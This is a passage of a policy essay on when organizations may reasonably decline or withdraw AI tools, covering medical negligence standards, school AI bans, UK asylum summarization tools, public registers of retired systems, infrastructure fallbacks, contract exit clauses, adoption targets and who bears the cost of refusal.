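An injured person who sues for negligence generally has to show that someone fell below a reasonable standard of care and that this caused the injury. English courts judge doctors by the standard set in two cases, which Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because staff had neither given him relaxant drugs nor restrained him. The hospital won because responsible doctors disagreed about whether those precautions were necessary. In *Bolitho* (1997), the court added that the doctors' opinion must have a logical basis.

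Several uses of AI could fail this test. Berz writes that using a device without regulatory approval is strong evidence of negligence. A doctor may also have to tell a patient if an AI tool is known to work worse for people like them. Hospitals can be at fault separately from their doctors. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* describes how a Romanian hospital could be liable for choosing, setting up or supervising a system carelessly, for example if a biased triage tool led it to miss illness in some groups of patients. A hospital in another country that switched on the original Epic sepsis model without checking it could face the same complaint, although it could reply that hundreds of other hospitals had done the same.

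Courts have had little chance to settle these questions. Sánchez cites a September 2026 article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor. These claims are only allegations and may take years to resolve.

### When not using AI is careless

At present a doctor who doesn't use AI is rarely at legal risk, because other competent doctors don't use it either. Sánchez calls this "not yet negligent." Writers on medical law expect this to change. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* suggests that doctors could face criticism for unreasonably failing to use a tool once it is validated, widely accepted and part of clinical guidelines, but adds that adopting a poorly validated tool too early could also be negligent. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance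 in the AI era* says that diagnosing with AI may become the normal standard. David Simon, a law professor, told Medical Economics (2025) that he thinks the change will happen gradually and in some specialties before others.

Courts have sometimes required a precaution before it was standard in an industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios and so missed the weather warnings, although most tug companies did not supply radios at the time. But a radio was cheap, easy to check and unlikely to cause harm. An AI tool can cause harm of its own, so the argument that everyone will soon use it is weaker against a hospital that declines it than it was against the tug owners.

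Berz goes further and denies that better average accuracy can create a duty to use AI. A tool may do worse for some groups of patients than its average suggests, and a doctor often can't tell why it reached an answer. In Berz's view, a duty arises only when the doctor's institution has endorsed the tool and the doctor has enough information to judge its advice. This protects doctors, but a hospital could free them from any duty to use a good tool just by refusing to endorse it, so a court would need a way to judge that refusal.

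Judge Learned Hand, who wrote the opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, later proposed a simple rule. Someone is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, or

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. In the earlier sepsis example, the tool prevented 0.56 serious harms a year on balance. If a court valued each at $1 million, the tool would be worth $560,000 a year, so a hospital that refused to spend $300,000 on it would look careless. Once false alarms doubled, the tool caused 0.28 more serious harms a year than it prevented, and a hospital that kept using it would look careless instead. Berz notes that English courts weigh these factors without treating them as a formula, but the example shows why a refusal needs a review date.

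A patient who proved that the refusal was careless might still fail to prove that it caused the harm. In that example, nurses using paper charts diagnosed 15 patients late each year, and the tool would have caught seven of them in time. If nothing more is known about a particular patient, the chance that the tool would have helped is 7 in 15, or 47%. A claimant in England normally has to show a chance above 50%, so all 15 could lose their claims even though the refusal delayed seven diagnoses.

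The harms of using an AI tool can be easier to trace than the harms of going without it. If a patient reacts badly to antibiotics given after a false alarm, the record leads back to the alert. Negligence law therefore tends to apply more readily to harm caused by AI than to harm caused by its absence, which gives cautious managers a reason to refuse even useful tools. Guidelines could partly correct this, because once a professional body recommends a tool, English courts expect anyone who departs from its guidance to explain why.

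Good records help an organization whether it uses AI or opts out. In the September 2026 article that Sánchez cites, Sokol advises doctors to write down why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve information under its control. A hospital that refused a tool and kept its test results would be much better placed to defend its decision than one that could say only that the technology seemed immature.

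### Schools that hold off

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States announced limits on students' use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

The districts have some reason to be careful. A student who has AI write an essay probably learns less than one who asks it to explain a difficult passage or set practice questions. If so, a narrower rule against having AI do students' work might protect learning as well as a complete ban.

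Waiting has option value only if someone is learning in the meantime. A district could let a few randomly chosen schools use an AI tutoring program and compare their students' results with those at other schools. It could also wait for results from districts that haven't banned AI, although their students may differ. A moratorium can't stop students from using AI at home, so it may widen the gap between students whose parents pay for a good AI tutor and students who have none.

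### Calls to suspend the UK's asylum tools

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, uses two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. One summarizes interviews with asylum seekers, and the other helps caseworkers search for information about conditions in the countries people have fled. In October 2026 the campaign organization Open Rights Group called on the Home Office to suspend both tools, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*.

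In a 2025 pilot, the Home Office removed 9% of the summaries because they were too inaccurate or incomplete. Between April and July 2026, its specialists checked 203 summaries from everyday use. They failed 22% at a first check. At a second, they examined 56 and failed 30, or 15% of the whole sample. Open Rights Group couldn't establish exactly what counted as a failure, and the sample was only about 0.3% of the estimated 70,000 cases in that period. If 15% of those cases had an unfit summary, that would be more than 10,000 cases.

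An unfit summary doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, because a careful caseworker can check the interview. Nobody has published how often caseworkers miss or misread facts when they work from the full transcript. Open Rights Group also points out that monthly decisions fell by about 42% from a year earlier and that the wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. These figures weaken the claim that the tools save time, but many other things could have slowed decisions.

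The case for suspension is strongest for the search tool. In August a minister confirmed that the Home Office had stopped testing it, so officials can't know whether it leaves out facts that matter. Someone wrongly returned to danger may have no chance to correct the mistake. The Home Office could suspend the tool, have caseworkers look up country information themselves, and bring the tool back if it did well in an independent test. For the summaries, it could first compare caseworkers who use the tool with some who read only the transcript.

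EU law would not require a quick decision in a case like this. The AI Act lists AI that helps examine asylum applications as high-risk, but an authority could argue that a summary is only preparatory work, which the Act can exempt. An authority already using the tool would have until August 2030 to comply.

### Public registers of refusals and retirements

The public can't learn much from a refusal or withdrawal that nobody records. Homeland Security's July list shows four retired uses. One was ICE's "Hurricane Score," which the agency had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people in immigration proceedings were to abscond. Another was a Coast Guard system for spotting people in distress in the water. FedScoop reports no official reason for retiring either, and a Brookings Institution researcher could only guess that the Hurricane Score had not worked as intended. The reasons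 would matter to anyone whom ICE had detained partly because of a high score, and to other rescue services considering a tool like the Coast Guard's.

Governments could require agencies to keep retired systems on their public lists and state when and why they stopped using each one, what replaced it, and what would lead them to bring it back. The lists could also include systems that agencies tested but decided not to use. Britain has a public register of algorithms, but the Home Office doesn't plan to list its asylum tools there, so a register's usefulness depends on a rule that makes agencies use it.

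Publishing an organization's reasons for refusing AI could help attackers. A water utility that wrote "we refused because contractors send reports from personal email accounts" would reveal a weakness it still had. It could give the full reason to a regulator and publish only a short category, such as "security," until it had fixed the problem. A register of refusals can also discourage refusal if refusing takes more paperwork than adopting. Agencies should therefore record refusals only after a formal test or proposal, on the same form they use for adoption.

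### Legal protection for documented refusals

A legislature could protect an organization that declines AI after a proper comparison. For example, a hospital would not be liable for failing to use a tool if it had measured its own results, written down its reasons and reviewed them within the past two years. Managers could then wait for good evidence without fearing that a court would later judge them by tools that had since improved.

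But organizations can produce documents without doing the work well. In a 2025 survey described in Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety*, 69% of American defense contractors said they complied with a federal security standard, but only 30% had passed a verified assessment. A hospital could protect itself with a poor comparison and go on diagnosing patients late. It could also lose interest in improving its paper charts once the documents were in order.

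Full immunity also isn't needed while courts rarely fault anyone for not using AI. A better rule would treat the record as evidence of reasonable care, which a patient could rebut by showing that the comparison was careless or out of date. The protection should cover only the choice not to use AI, so a hospital would still be liable for running its paper charts badly.

Employees who switch a system off may need protection more than their employers do. Article 26 requires organizations to give overseers authority and support, but a nurse who stops an expensive tool during a busy night could still fear for their job. A rule against punishing people who stop a system in good faith would burden employers little. They could still investigate repeated stops and retrain the people responsible, since some staff might use the rule to avoid tools they dislike.

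### Required fallbacks for critical infrastructure

American law requires little evidence that operators of essential services can manage without computers. According to Help Net Security, a George Mason University study of 292 policy documents on critical infrastructure from 2000 to 2025 found only eight recovery requirements for systems that control physical equipment, and seven of them amounted to telling the government about a failure. Requirements depend heavily on the regulator. Dam operators have to meet engineering standards, while organizations under general cyber policy may only have to keep a plan on file.

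The researchers propose that operators be required to keep non-digital fallbacks, such as mechanical interlocks and analog governors, which hold equipment in a safe state during an attack. They also want evidence that each safeguard addresses a particular physical danger, and federal money to help with the cost. Like the smaller chlorine pump, such a fallback would also limit the harm from a faulty or hijacked AI system.

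A uniform rule could require the wrong equipment. The study describes security measures that followed the rules but created new dangers, including electronic locks that trapped people during fires. A mandatory manual valve would also be useless if nobody practiced using it, and earlier evidence suggests that many backup plans go unpracticed. Regulators could instead require a result. For example, a water works would have to show in a yearly drill that it can keep the water safe for 72 hours with its control network switched off, using whatever method suits the plant.

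Small utilities would struggle to pay for this, and their customers are often the least able to afford higher bills. Public funding is reasonable because other communities benefit too. A town without safe water needs help from its neighbors, and an attack that fails is less likely to spread. The funding should depend on passing the drill, or utilities might buy equipment and never use it. The study counted requirements in documents, not what operators do, so some operators may already do much more than the rules require. Its documents were also mostly about defense and national security.

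### Exit terms in contracts

The wrong contract can make it impractical for an organization to withdraw from AI. M-25-21 advises agencies to consider terms that prevent *vendor lock-in*, which means depending too heavily on one supplier to leave. A companion memorandum on buying AI also addresses lock-in, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration announces overhaul of federal AI policy*. Stanford HAI reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, suggests hospitals use contracts to make developers carry a fair share of liability.

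A useful exit clause would let the buyer switch off the AI without penalty, export its data in a format other software can read, and keep the logs. It would also require the vendor to give notice before replacing the underlying model. The right to switch off the AI matters most when it is built into a larger product, such as patient-record software.

Vendors will charge for such terms. Suppose an alert tool costs $200,000 a year for three years, and the vendor wants $10,000 a year more for the right to leave after the first year. A hospital that leaves at that point has paid an extra $10,000 and saves $400,000, while one that stays pays an extra $30,000. The clause is worth buying if the chance of wanting to leave is above about 7%, which is low given how often organizations drop AI projects.

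Small buyers may not be offered an exit clause. A rural clinic has little power to bargain with a large software company, so a legal right to leave would help it more than advice to negotiate one. Vendors would then spread the cost over all their customers, including those who never leave. That cost is probably acceptable for tools that can injure people but excessive for one that schedules meetings. An exit clause also can't restore skills that staff have lost.

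OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 2026 to require that the language models they buy follow its "Unbiased AI Principles." Agencies already rewriting their contracts for this purpose could add exit terms at the same time.

### Adoption targets and the right to decline

Targets for adopting AI can make a sound refusal count as a failure. Federal agencies have to assess their "maturity" in adopting AI, and the British government wants the NHS to be the world's "most AI-enabled care system," as Berz notes. A manager who withdraws a bad tool does worse on such a measure than one who never checks the tool.

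One remedy would be to forbid adoption targets unless each unit can decline a system for recorded reasons. But a right to decline can give reluctant managers an easy excuse. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* lists a risk-averse culture among the obstacles to adoption, alongside shortages of skilled staff and procurement problems. According to OPM, some federal agencies treated every use of AI in hiring as high-impact. If such agencies could refuse a tool by filling in a form, they might never try many useful ones.

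Governments can avoid much of this problem by setting targets for results instead of AI use. For example, the NHS could ask hospitals to cut late sepsis diagnoses by a fifth. A hospital that met the target with better paper charts would have succeeded, and one that refused every tool while its results got worse would have to explain why. Where a government wants to encourage AI, it could set a target for the number of systems that agencies test fairly, and count tests that end in refusal toward the target.

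### Who bears the cost when an organization says no

The people harmed by a refusal are often not the ones who made it. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening among about 53,000 women. A program that screens 100,000 women and declines a comparable system might leave about 140 cancers to be found later. Some of those cancers would never have caused trouble, and the program might have good reasons for caution, but any harm from the delay would fall on the women screened rather than on the program's managers. Adopting a bad system can also harm people who didn't make the decision, as it did in Arkansas, where people lost hours of care.

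Under negligence law, if a hospital refuses an AI tool for good reasons and a patient's sepsis goes unnoticed, the patient usually gets nothing because nobody has been careless. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* argues that medical AI calls for a system that includes compensation as well as standards and investigation. A no-fault fund could pay patients harmed by a delayed diagnosis, whether or not the hospital used AI. It would be expensive, since it would also cover ordinary errors that have nothing to do with AI.

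How much an organization owes people depends partly on whether they can go elsewhere. A private clinic that tells patients its radiologists work without AI leaves them free to choose another clinic, if they can afford it. People can't choose a different asylum office or water supplier. Organizations like these should weigh the losses that opting out would cause others, publish an estimate of them and give those affected a way to object. The only hospital in an area could decline to run a mammography tool itself but send images to a program that uses it, so patients would still benefit.

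Refusal can also benefit people outside the organization. A utility that keeps its pumps off the network makes an attack on the whole region harder, while its own customers pay for the extra staff. If they alone pay, the utility will probably do less of this than the region needs, which is the best reason for sharing the cost through taxes. Taxes should not subsidize every refusal, though. A school district that bans AI tutoring saves money, but students who would have learned more with it lose that benefit, so the district could reasonably be asked to spend some of the savings on human tutors.
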